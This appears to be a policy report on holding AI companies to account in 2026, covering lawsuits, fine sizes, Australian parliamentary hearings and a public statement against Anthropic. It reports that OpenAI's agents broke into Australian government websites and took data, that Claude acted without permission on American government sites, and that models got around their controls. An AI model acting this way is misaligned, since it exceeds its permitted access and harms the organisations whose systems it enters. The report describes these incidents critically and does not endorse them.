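A deception case doesn't require a break-in, because the wrong is what the company told its customers. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv Technologies, which sells AI security scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. The settlement banned unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it did nothing for the injured student, who hadn't bought the scanner. A frontier developer that exaggerated its safeguards might similarly have to let customers cancel their contracts.

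On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court on behalf of the general public. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. The groups' evidence includes cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could someday destroy humanity. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence that models got around their controls credible but considers the claims about human extinction speculative.

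Judges usually issue orders to protect particular people from a harm those people can prove, and prefer the narrowest order that works. An order halting an industry would be far broader. The companies will probably question whether four advocacy groups are the right plaintiffs, and whether a judge rather than a legislature should decide. A narrower request, such as an order to keep agents off the open internet during hacking tests, would be easier to grant. But if the case gets past its early stages, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents even if they eventually lose. The Tumbler Ridge families have not yet won damages, but they have obtained an order requiring OpenAI to publish most of the attacker's conversations.

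### What a maximum fine means to a company with $50 billion in revenue

California can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is proportional to a $1 fine for someone who earns $50,000 a year.

The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, that is $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. The same share of a $50,000 salary is $1,500. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to fine the company that much.

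The difference matters to a company deciding whether to break a rule. Suppose its safety framework requires another month of testing, which would cost $50 million in lost sales. The company would come out $49 million ahead by skipping the tests, even if California were certain to catch it and impose the full $1 million fine. If it instead risked the EU's maximum fine, skipping the tests would lose money on average once the chance of that fine exceeded one in thirty.

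Both figures are maximums, which regulators seldom impose at first. The comparisons also use revenue rather than profit, so a $1.5 billion fine would hurt a company that loses money more than they suggest. Even a small Californian fine could have wider effects, because the attorney general would have to set out the violation in public, and injured people and shareholders could use the findings in their own lawsuits. But a state that wants the fine itself to deter a large company would have to tie it to revenue, as Europe does.

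### OpenAI and Anthropic before Australia's parliament

Australia had no AI safety law to enforce against OpenAI, so much of its response took place in public. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe* (2026) reported that an Australian inquiry called the two companies' chief executives to appear in late September. Neither company attended a Senate hearing on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). A parliament can summon a witness in its own country, but it has no practical way to compel someone in California to appear.

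Five days later, both companies sent senior staff to a joint parliamentary committee in Sydney. Sam Altman declined to appear, so OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The companies had reasons to cooperate, as Pearlman notes that they want public acceptance for the data centres and research labs they are building up in Australia.

Kwon repeated OpenAI's apology, but the committee also drew out more useful facts, which Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in if OpenAI had not written to it. OpenAI's agents had obtained data from at least five Australian government websites, and the company had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. Most of those organisations have never been named, so the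 public had heard about only a small part of the problem.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had looked for similar cases on Australian government systems and found none. He added that Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Three days later, Anthropic published cases of Claude acting without permission on American government websites. Orr's answer was about Australia, so the later disclosure doesn't contradict it. But the episode shows that what a forum learns depends on what its members ask. A member who had asked about other countries' governments might have learned about the American cases before Anthropic published them.

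OpenAI promised to notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information, and to review its agents' tests back to November 2025. Both companies said publicly that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, which will make it harder for them to lobby against it.

The government went further in November, when it accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. One was only to "consider" mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, not to introduce it. The government at first published only the recommendations. The full review by the prime minister's department (PM&C), *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, has chapters on reporting duties and criminal offences. Ministers also plan legislation in 2027 and a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after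 OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review had begun before the hearing, so the break-in did more than the committee to prompt these plans. The committee's achievement was to get the admissions and promises on the record.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

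The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, safety researchers, and people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. A group this mixed is unlikely to share one political motive, although some members run AI companies of their own. The number of signatories shows how widespread the distrust is, but the accusations need separate evidence.

Some of that evidence is public. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, and did tell investors it expected to meet its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. But Anthropic announced the February change openly, so "quietly" is an unfair description of it.

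Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, after Coxon wrote that it was "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, from which, seven months earlier, it had removed the promise to pause. The spokesperson compared Anthropic with its rivals, but the signatories ask whether it is safe at all, and even the best safeguards in the industry may not be good enough.

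The statement, which had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, had no visible effect on the share sale. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors had already read about catastrophic risks in the prospectus, and they were judging whether the shares would make money rather than the safety of bystanders.

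The sale did give Anthropic's new shareholders a right the signatories lack, to sue if the company misled them about its safeguards.
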